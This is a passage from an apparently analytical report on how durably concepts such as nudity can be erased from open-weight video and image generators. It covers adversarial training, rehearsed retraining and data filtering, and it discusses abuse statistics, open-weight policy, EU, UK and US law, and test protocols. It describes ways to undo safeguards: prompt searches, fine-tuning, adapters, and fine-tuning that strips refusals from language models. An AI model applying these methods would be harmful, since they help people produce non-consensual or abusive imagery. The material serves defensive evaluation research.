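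The module without either addition left 34.9 per cent on the paraphrased prompts. Adding only the adversarial search reduced that to 20.9 per cent, and adding only the mask reduced it to 26.3 per cent. The mask's effect is surprising because it was meant to protect other content. In T2VUnlearning, by contrast, removing a similar term made nudity rarer.

Receler had some failures that its averages don't show. Cars still appeared in 62 per cent of images from paraphrased prompts. Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell brought back nudity in only 1.1 per cent of images but violence in 59.2 per cent, perhaps because violence has no single appearance that a module can learn to block. Another attack, P4D, brought back nudity in 31.2 per cent. Users can also combine separately trained modules and choose which concepts to erase, as Huang and colleagues mention, so a user who has the weights can choose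 to erase none.

Among later methods, STEREO also trains against adversarial inputs. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it held up better against input search than when it was given images already begun. According to *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ReCARE puts more emphasis on preserving harmless concepts that often appear alongside the erased one.

Recent papers treat the problem as unsolved. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that erased image models remain vulnerable to fixed and adaptive attackers and draw harmless concepts less well. It attributes this to methods that select the neurons to edit only once, at the start, although the relevant neurons change during training. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that robust erasure must eliminate the paths by which noise turns into a picture of the concept, since blocking particular text triggers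 leaves those paths open.

No video erasure method appears to have used adversarial training yet. Li and colleagues used adversarial prompts only to test FADE after training. Zhou and colleagues report that Uni-AdaVD, which runs on video models, strongly resists adversarial prompts. However, it works during generation and leaves the original weights unchanged.

One obstacle is heavy computation, which Xu and colleagues give as one reason image erasure methods are hard to adapt to video. AdvUnlearn took 78.6 seconds per round with a full inner search, or about 22 hours for the whole run. With a one-step search, it took 12.1 seconds per round, or about three and a half hours in total. If the time grows in proportion to the number of search steps, a round with the full search takes about eight times as long as a round with no search. At that ratio, T2VUnlearning would take 16 to 32 hours per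 concept instead of two to four. A company that can train a video model easily has enough computing power for this.

Deciding where to apply the training is harder. A protected text encoder would do little for Wan, because the original encoder is public and could be swapped back in. Training the video network would be harder to undo this way, but in the image experiments, robustness and picture quality conflicted most when the corresponding network was trained.

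### Covering more descriptions

A developer can also broaden an erasure without simulating an attacker. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a single keyword defines a visual concept poorly. For example, an image model can draw Barack Obama from his name or from a description such as the first Black US president, so it may still be able to draw him from the description after his name is erased.

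Their method, Diversified Unlearning, pairs prompts about the concept with matching prompts about a harmless substitute. If $e$ is the concept, $a$ the substitute and $k$ a context, training minimizes

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(k + e) - \epsilon_\theta(k + a)\big\|^2$$

over many contexts. The edited model $\theta'$ learns to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as the original model $\theta$ treats "a man waving". Because the context is the same on both sides, the model has less reason to forget waving or to draw men less well. For methods that edit attention weights directly, whole sentences caused the model to forget the contexts too, so the researchers blend context vectors into only those tokens that name the concept.

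The researchers report roughly a 50 per cent improvement on a GPT-based score for celebrity erasure. The erased models also resisted three recovery attacks better, and the researchers conclude from this that the method erases concepts more fundamentally. But those attacks use prompts or added noise and don't change the weights, so resisting them is evidence of broader suppression.

The training objective does not account for later retraining, which can build a new link from a word to a picture however many old links the erasure broke. T2VUnlearning's use of varied prompts greatly improved suppression on video models, but it likewise did not train the network to resist later updates.

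### Rehearsing the retraining

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep retraining from restoring an erased concept. The method makes a temporary copy of an erased image model and briefly trains the copy on pictures of the concept. It then adjusts the original model so that, if someone repeated that training, the model would generate the concept badly and get worse at generating related things. The method repeats these steps many times before the developer releases the adjusted model.

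The mathematics for one small training step shows how this could work. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's error on the concept and $h$ the gradient of its error on related harmless content. A step of size $\tau$ changes the two errors by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{concept}} \approx -\tau\|g\|^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{related}} \approx -\tau\, g \cdot h.$$

The method makes $g$ short, so each step reduces the error only slightly. With $\tau = 0.1$, a gradient of length 2 reduces the error by 0.4, while one of length 1 reduces it by 0.1. The method also pushes $g \cdot h$ below zero, so that relearning nudity makes the model worse at drawing people. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. They target related concepts because a model that still draws skin well can relearn nudity more easily.

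These approximations are accurate only near the released weights. In one example, after one step of retraining, the model generated nothing human for the prompt "woman". Over the next 11 steps, women gradually reappeared in its output, though the pictures remained poor.

The table shows the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that contained nudity. Before erasure, the figure was 97.2 per cent. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary erasure, and the second is for erasure with rehearsed retraining. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if the prompt were empty.

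| Erasure (image model) | Before retraining | 50 steps on nudity | 300 steps on nudity | 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, whole network | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

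Rehearsal slowed the return of nudity but didn't stop it. The clearest gain was for ESD, where the recovered share after 300 steps fell from 54 to 34 per cent. For SDD it fell only from 55 to 50 per cent. For UCE it was 25 per cent with or without rehearsal, so the lower final rate came from more thorough erasure at the start. The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 images, so gaps of five or six points could be chance.

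The results were more encouraging for harmless retraining, after which all four rehearsed versions stayed below 8 per cent. This matters for hobbyists who fine-tune a model without any interest in nudity. But rehearsal did almost nothing against adversarial prompts. A prompt attack succeeded in 62.7 per cent of cases against the rehearsed version of RECE and 64.8 per cent against the ordinary one.

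Other researchers have studied how harmless fine-tuning can accidentally restore erased concepts. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that this problem also affects companies that sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping their weights private. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose ResAlign, a more resilient erasure method for image models, in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. Pan, Gao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, take inspiration from networks' tendency to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

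Stronger suppression doesn't guarantee slower relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method meant to delay relearning and measures that delay. Applying the full method to ESD on an image model reduced the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.330. But the delay score fell from 538 to 517, so the model that generated less nudity relearned it slightly faster.

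Defences of this kind have a longer record in language models, including tests by people who hadn't developed them. The best-known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues. According to a forum post, *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, models treated with TAR continue to refuse harmful requests after an attack. Re-tests by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues were much less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and that the treated models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities.

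O'Brien and colleagues say that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques for language models. A rehearsal prepares a model for the kinds of retraining its developer simulated, but a real adversary can choose another kind. Gao and colleagues took one precaution against this by using test pictures from a different image model than their training pictures. But they designed both the defence and the tests, and the tests stopped at 300 steps. TAR's record is a good reason to treat their figures as an upper estimate of durability.

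### Leaving the concept out of the training data

Filtering takes place before the model is trained. Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to *HOSE* (2026), the developers removed explicit or unsafe images and their captions while assembling the training data. *A Concept is More Than a Word* reports that they used an automatic classifier to find the images, and that unsafe concepts often persist in models despite such filtering. Huang and colleagues also warn that filtering and retraining may not fully remove a concept.

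The unedited Wan2.2-5B and HunyuanVideo generate nudity at high rates, so any filtering by the developers of today's open video models didn't keep it out.

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from Deep Ignorance, a study of language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted some of the models to lack specialist biology knowledge that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons.

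The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, which made up between 8 and 9.5 per cent of the total. A milder version sent some of them to a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

On questions that gave the model no answer choices to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects didn't clearly drop. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They estimate that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't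 restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

The amount of fine-tuning was large for such tests, but it used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be a shortage of good training material. The biology collection they used is part of a set of texts and test questions that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to produce.

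That obstacle hardly exists for nudity, because pictures and footage are plentiful. It is also weak for a famous face, because an adversary can easily find photographs. We therefore can't infer from the Deep Ignorance result how many training steps a filtered video model would withstand.

A video model may also need less new information. One trained without nudity would still learn about skin from faces and hands, body shape from people in close-fitting clothes, and movement from dancers and swimmers. A new input might combine some of this knowledge, and a short training run could supply the rest. Gao and colleagues' argument about skin applies equally to filtered and erased models. A filter that also removed this material would make the model worse at depicting ordinary people.

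O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. In other experiments, filtering did not reliably prevent toxic language, and they suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic. Nudity falls somewhere between the two, since it involves both specific anatomy and general knowledge of bodies. A particular person's face is precise knowledge, but hobbyists make adapters to teach a model that kind of detail from a few pictures.

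The experiment by Pham, Marshall and colleagues with a missing handwritten digit provides some evidence for filtering in image models. But a handwritten digit is a far simpler concept than nudity, and the researchers kept the weights fixed.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered language models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, an image-to-video model could generate video of a face that was missing from its training data if the user supplied a photograph of it.

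### Cost, damage and effort to undo

The table shows the best-documented example of each strategy. The figures for AdvUnlearn and meta-unlearning come from image models and those for Deep Ignorance come from language models, so they indicate rough scale but can't be used to rank the strategies directly.

| | Adversarial training (AdvUnlearn) | Rehearsed retraining (meta-unlearning) | Data filtering (Deep Ignorance) |
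|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 22 hours on one workstation card per concept | Simulated training runs inside every update | Under 1% extra computing, but the model must be trained from scratch |
| Harm to other content | Image distance rises from 16.7 to 19.3 | Image distance changes by 3 points or less compared with ordinary erasure | No clear loss on benchmarks, though up to 9.4% of documents go |
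| Effort to undo | Restoring the original encoder may suffice | Nudity partly returns within 50 to 300 steps | Resists 10,000 steps, but not a supplied passage |

Filtering looks cheapest and most durable only for a developer who is about to train a new model and already knows what to leave out. If a public figure asks a month after training for her likeness to be removed, the developer would have to filter the data and train the model again from scratch. Adversarial training and rehearsal can start from existing weights, so they are the only practical choices for changing a model such as Wan2.2.

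The strategies can complement one another. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a language model's internal processing of harmful material. The combination resisted several attacks better than filtering alone, and circuit breaking also stopped the model from using a passage supplied in the prompt. But none of their models, including those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The equivalent for video would be to retrain a model and then give it a photograph, and both steps are routine for people who customise open video models.

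## What recovery means for models already released

Every defence against retraining depends on the adversary starting from the protected model. The original weights of Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX are public, so an adversary can download the unerased version with less effort than any search or training run would take.

### What a developer can't take back

Deleting the original from its official page would do little, because other people hold copies and can upload them again. In May 2025 Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models customised for sexual content, banned models that reproduce real people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that users then organised to archive more than 5,000 of the banned models and moved them to Hugging Face, a larger and more general host. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to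 remove them.

Cleaning the training data afterwards doesn't fix models already released either. LAION-5B, the image collection behind the early Stable Diffusion models, came out in March 2022. A researcher reported child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024. People still commonly use models trained on the original version.

Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for video models, some of them specialised for sexual content. An adapter made for the original model would usually still fit the erased version, because erasure doesn't change the shape of the weight matrices. The adapter might well bring the concept back, since erasure tends to change the weights only slightly, but this would need testing on video models.

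Recovery results therefore matter most for weights that haven't been released yet. If Alibaba erased nudity from Wan3.0 before publishing it, there would be no public unerased version to use instead. The protection would last as long as the erasure withstood attempts to reverse it by searching or retraining. The same applies to MAGI-2, whose weights Sand.ai plans to release.

### Where erasure still helps

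A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't give customers access to the original, so an erasure mainly has to withstand typed prompts. The company can use T2VUnlearning or CleanVideo for this even if the same model is available elsewhere without protection. The same applies to an app built on Wan2.2, provided its users never have access to the weights.

Erasure can also protect people who download a model and run it unmodified. They have no reason to look for an older version, so they use the default file. This protection works better if the developer merges the change into the weights. Stable Diffusion 1.0 instead came with a separate filter for explicit images, which users could easily switch off, and Kamachee and colleagues conclude that it was not a substantial barrier to misuse.

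Ordinary tests are best suited to accidental nudity, because the user isn't trying to undo the erasure. But many test prompts ask for nudity more or less openly. Researchers would have to run a large sample of harmless requests to find out how often a model produces nudity unasked.

### What the abuse figures can show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*. The 26,362 per cent rise announced in the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) is based on an earlier count of 3,440. Because the count started at 13, the percentage is less informative than the number of videos. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material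 online*, reports that 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI.

The total for AI images and videos together grew much less, by 14 per cent to 8,029. Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 still images for 2025, and the growth rate implies about 7,000 for 2024. If the two years' counts are comparable, stills fell by about a third while videos multiplied, so some offenders may have switched from stills to video. Stills have since risen again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images, excluding video, for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

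The IWF (2026) says that these counts depend partly on where analysts look, and that AI material remains a small share of what they handle. The counts are strong evidence of a growing harm, but because they don't identify the models offenders used, they don't show how much of it comes from open-weight models.

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open models people use for sexual content in general. They counted search results for ten popular families of video model in sexual and non-sexual parts of Reddit and Civitai, mostly in autumn 2025. The table shows each family's share of the sexual results divided by its share of the non-sexual results, so a value above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content.

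| Model family | Reddit results | Customised models on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the first four families are disproportionately used for sexual content, but only Wan fits that description on all three measures. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each fit it on only one. Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91 per cent of the rest, so its prominence there mostly reflects its general popularity. The exact values are also uncertain, since a note in the paper puts Wan's Reddit ratio at 1.39. The counts include consensual adult material, which Kamachee and colleagues treat as a proxy for non-consensual material.

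Researchers have run many erasure experiments on CogVideoX, but it made up only 0.6 per cent of the sexual results on Reddit. Erasure results on Wan are a better guide to the models people use for sexual content.

### The dispute over open weights

The IWF wants companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before releasing them, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, backs binding legislation and says companies must build "tools which cannot be abused this way". Taken literally, that requirement would rule out releasing the weights of any capable video model, because further training can teach it what its developer left out.

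Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced if it trains on poorly filtered data, adds no adequate safeguards and then publishes the weights. They call most current unlearning brittle, but they think a partial barrier is still worth having. They don't conclude that developers should stop releasing open models, and they say that open weights spread power more widely and make independent safety research possible.

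Defenders of open models usually argue from marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If Wan2.2 already generates nudity on a home computer, another model of similar quality adds little risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) makes the related argument that providers should not be liable for other people's misuse or jailbreaks if they take proper precautions and their systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes.

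Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still reduce harm. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, so an obstacle that an expert could get past might stop them.

That argument is weaker for obstacles inside the model. A teenager who uses an undressing site never touches the weights, because the site's operator has already done the technical work. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures from the research company Graphika showing that 34 such providers drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. An erasure protects the victims of these sites only if it stops the operators, who have the motive and the time to undo it. Blocking access to the sites would be closer to the piracy example.

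Stable Diffusion offers a rough test of what happens when a developer releases a safer model while the old one stays available. Stability AI trained versions 1.x on largely unfiltered images, then filtered explicit images out for 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company included explicit images again in the next model, SDXL, after users complained. On Civitai they found 37,075 customised models tagged as sexual for 1.x, 186 for 2.x and 19,015 for SDXL.

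Most of that 200-fold drop was not specific to sexual content. For 1.x there were 0.49 sexual models for every non-sexual one, which implies about 76,000 non-sexual models. For 2.x the ratio was 0.20, which implies only about 930. The number of non-sexual models therefore fell about 80-fold, and the number of sexual models fell about two and a half times as much. People rarely used the filtered model for sexual content, as supporters of safeguards would hope, but they mostly kept using the older version, so the safer release didn't take the capability away from anyone. This supports the marginal-risk argument in cases where a new model is no better than what is already available.

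The argument is weaker for models that can do something new. Anyone could download an image generator in 2024, yet the IWF found 13 AI abuse videos that year and thousands the next. Whichever models people used, harm could still grow beyond what was possible with the tools already in circulation. A release that adds longer clips, sound or better likenesses from a photograph deserves more scrutiny than one that only matches Wan2.2.

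Publishing weights does help research. Xie and colleagues needed the weights of CogVideoX and Wan to show that erased concepts can return. A developer could give vetted researchers the same access without publishing the weights, but it would then choose who gets to test its claims. The benefit to competition is harder to assess. An open-weight model now ranks among the top three video models in user votes, so the competition is real, but the ranking can't show how much of it would remain if developers kept their weights private.

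Both sides have little evidence about developers' own safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten model families, and none described staged release, tests of the model after harmful fine-tuning, or unlearning or similar training against sexual content. Alibaba wrote only one sentence about data filtering. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos discussed testing for sexual content at any length. Half of the licences mentioned non-consensual imagery, but a developer can hardly enforce a licence against someone running the model in private.

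The researchers also wrote to all ten developers. Only the CogVideoX team replied. It said it had filtered the data and tested for explicit content, but did not explain how. The researchers read only English-language material, and developers may do more than they report. Still, it seems that researchers, rather than developers, erase concepts from open video models, and that they do so after release.

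### What the law asks of developers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The new points in Article 5, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibit placing such systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. The same prohibitions cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

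A general video model isn't made to produce such material, so its developer's safeguards matter. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that the ban also covers systems for which this output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and whose provider hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures".

A developer could argue that an erased model passes this test. It rarely produces nudity under ordinary prompts, and a person who retrains it has arguably made a different system. The word "reasonable" may also help the developer, because it leaves room to ask what they could have done with the methods available. An earlier draft from the European Parliament exempted providers with "effective" safety measures, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*, and that word suggests judging the measures by their results.

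But a regulator could answer that recovery is foreseeable. Researchers have brought concepts back in erased image models with minutes of training, and people download open video models largely to customise them. A safeguard that users can skip by not loading a file would be especially hard to call adequate. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards, and both work best when the provider controls the running model. An easily reversed erasure could plausibly count towards compliance for a hosted service that also filters its output. It looks doubtful on its own for downloadable weights, particularly if the developer never filtered the training data or tested the model after retraining.

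Which concept the developer erases also matters. The rule on intimate imagery protects any identifiable person, so erasing a list of names would do little to satisfy it. Erasing nudity fits the rule better, although the rule doesn't prohibit nudity as such.

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is only one component of a system, so it isn't clear whether the ban covers a download of the weights alone. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The digital-rights network EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the prohibitions and used the wrong procedure.

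Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a think-tank count reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't regulate models, so developers can comply without erasing any concepts, and durable erasure gives them no legal advantage under it. In Arkansas, however, Act 827 of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology that someone used to make deepfakes, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". As in the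 EU, a court would have to decide whether an erasure that fails after brief retraining counts as a reasonable safeguard.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply tools for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, electronic files and services. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister described fine-tuned models as the gap that the offence would close. The offence doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to install safeguards.

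Erasure could still affect who breaks this law. Someone who retrains an erased model to produce abuse images has adapted it for that use, which is an offence even before the model generates anything. With an unerased model, they may not need to adapt it, although making the images is still a crime. Even erasure that is easy to undo could therefore force an offender to take a step that prosecutors can prove, but only if the unerased model isn't available.

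The offence's start date is less clear. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026, but the official text of 25 August still marked this offence as not in force.

### Protection outside the weights

A filter on a hosted service can check every frame of a finished clip, whatever the prompt, so it can catch content that the erasure missed even if it appears for only three frames. It will also block some harmless clips. OpenAI used several layers of safeguards for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, including filtered training data, checks on prompts and images, and account suspensions. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no one who used the service at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

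Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that it won't be misused. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok began misusing its image-editing feature, which at the peak generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. xAI had deliberately allowed sexual content in its video generator. Unlike the developer of an open model, though, xAI could change Grok for everyone at once.

Model-sharing sites can't erase anything from a model, but they can make the original and its sexual adapters harder to find. Civitai's ban on likenesses forced the banned models off the site, but they resurfaced elsewhere. Under Britain's new offence, a host that didn't know a user's upload was an abuse-image generator commits no offence if it removes the file promptly on finding out. This gives hosts a reason to act once they know what they are storing, but it doesn't require them to search for such files,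 which Kamachee and colleagues want them to do. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission sent questions about undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, none of which is a main distributor of open video models.

Provenance marks are signals in a file that identify it as AI-generated. Since 2 December, EU law has also required machine-readable marks from generators that were on the market before August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Marks can help a platform detect a fake political speech, but they do much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even when every viewer knows the video is fake. Users of an open model may also be able to skip the step that adds the mark, just as they can leave out a safety filter.

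Staged release is the only one of these measures that can prevent an unprotected original from becoming public. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, and erases concepts or retrains the model before publishing any weights. This takes time and money, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that it burdens small developers and academics more than large companies. A trial period also helps little if the developer doesn't look for the right problem. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing Stable Diffusion 1.0, but the test reportedly didn't include attempts to produce non-consensual intimate images.

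## Tests that would establish durable erasure

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights after erasing a concept needs tests that could show the erasure can be undone. If a tester fails to recover the concept, that shows only that the erasure withstood the methods and effort the tester used, so any claim of durability has to state both.

A claim of durable erasure can specify an adversary and the resources that adversary has, as burglary ratings for safes do. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer might similarly claim that someone who has only the erased weights, 50 clips of the concept and 100 hours on one data-centre chip can't raise the nudity rate above 5 per cent in any of ten attempts.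 These numbers are invented, but another laboratory could check such a claim.

The adversary's budget in the test has to be realistic. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), on defences for image classifiers, warns against artificially limiting the adversary's computing power. The number of attempts also matters, because an adversary can repeat a failed run. If each training run has a 20 per cent chance of restoring the concept, five independent runs have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success.

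### From ordinary prompts to retraining

The protocol below starts with what any user can do and ends with what a determined owner of the weights can do.

| Test | What the tester may do | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and varied prompts | Name, paraphrase or describe the concept | Weights, sampler, safeguards | Score for each kind of prompt, beside the original model's |
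| Prompt search | Look for real words that revive the concept | Weights, sampler, safeguards | Best and typical results, number of attempts |
| Frozen-weight probing | Fit inputs that nobody could type | Weights, sampler, test prompts | Recovered share, cost of the search |
| Benign fine-tuning | Train on footage without the concept | Amount of training, test prompts | Scores during training, for related and unrelated footage |
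| Targeted fine-tuning | Train on the concept itself | Footage and training method | Scores during training, beside those of a control model |

Passing one test is weak evidence that a method will pass the others. UCE, for instance, withstood harmless fine-tuning of an image model but did badly against input search. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that testing only fine-tuning is incomplete for language models, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. Testers should also combine tests, since retraining followed by a prompt search recovered far more from AdvUnlearn than either did alone.

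Even the prompt tests need more variety than most papers give them. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduces a benchmark for image models that covers 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and company logos. It tests each concept by name and by descriptions that avoid the name, such as "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" for "dog". After erasure with MACE, objects appeared in 1.4 per cent of images when the prompt named them, but in 29.5 per cent when a long description replaced the name.

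Interpreting such results requires the original model's scores. Before erasure, long descriptions produced the object in 76.8 per cent of images, so more than a third of that ability remained afterwards. For celebrities, the unedited model produced the right face from a long description only 7.5 per cent of the time. A near-zero score on those prompts after erasure is therefore little evidence that the concept was erased, because the original model rarely succeeded on them either.

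Before using prompt search or frozen-weight probing on an erased model, the tester should try the search on a model that certainly still has the concept, such as an unedited one running with a negative prompt. If the search can't recover the concept there, its failure on the erased model isn't evidence of erasure. Tuning the search is fair, since an adversary would do it, but each trial should count towards the budget. Xie and colleagues, for example, adjusted the length of the fitted input for certain objects and erasure methods. Scoring the tuned search on prompts not used for tuning would keep lucky choices from inflating the measured recovery.

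### What harmless training can reveal

Benign fine-tuning matters for ordinary customisation, but it can also help show whether knowledge was removed. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has truly lost some knowledge, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. They tested two defences for language models, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, but training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. TAR, which simulates later retraining, lost much of its protection after the model was trained on material that TAR's developers had wanted it to retain.

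It is hard to decide which training data counts as harmless. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for language models, varies how closely the training text relates to the forgotten subject. Closely related text revived more of the old answers, but even barely relevant text raised the scores. A tester could vary footage in the same way by erasing nudity from a video model, then training one copy on landscapes, one on people in winter clothes and one on swimmers. If nudity returned after training on landscapes, that would be strong evidence that the model had kept the concept. The evidence would be weaker after training on swimmers, because that footage teaches the model a good deal about bodies.

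*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests language models under the useful rule that the training data must not directly contain the content being tested for. The image experiment that trained a model on nude men and then tested it for nude women followed much the same rule.

### How a weak test makes an erasure look strong

Qi and colleagues also repeated the original tests of RepNoise and TAR with small changes. RepNoise's developers had reported that the protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the model from the worst run was almost as harmful as the unprotected model in two of the three settings.

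TAR's original tests used multiple-choice questions about biology that could contribute to weapons, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The developers reported that two attacks had failed completely and a third had raised the score to about 45 per cent. When testers ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR. An earlier version of TAR also scored above 45 per cent without retraining when the testers used the model's usual chat format and marked its written answers.

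Averages can hide failures too. The TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, but only two of them used LoRA adapters, and those two largely broke the defence. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a score of 25 per cent and two raise it to 60. The mean is 27.5 per cent, which looks like a success, but anyone who chooses one of those two attacks gets 60. To establish durability against an adversary, the tester should report the result of the best attack as well as the average. The average is more relevant to a developer concerned only about hobbyists who restore nudity by accident.

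Qi and colleagues also recommend testing each defence with attacks designed for it. They noticed that training against TAR became unstable in the first few steps, and a more stable form of training got past the defence. For FADE on a video model, the equivalent would be a search aimed at its prompt router.

Testing a defence after only one fixed number of training updates can also mislead. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests six defences for language models, measuring harmful behaviour and general capability as the number of updates grows. Plotting these measurements would show whether a defence had stopped the attack or only delayed it.

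### A control that never learned the concept

Even with a complete curve, a tester needs a control to distinguish relearning from new learning. The strictest control is a model with the same architecture and training as the original, except that its data never contained the concept. The tester trains the erased model and the control on the same footage and compares their curves.

The table gives an invented example. Before erasure, a video model shows a recognisable garbage truck in 80 per cent of frames when prompted for one. Two erasure methods each reduce this to 2 per cent, and the control also scores 2 per cent because the classifier misclassifies some frames.

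| Training steps (invented data) | Erased by method A (%) | Erased by method B (%) | Never-trained control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
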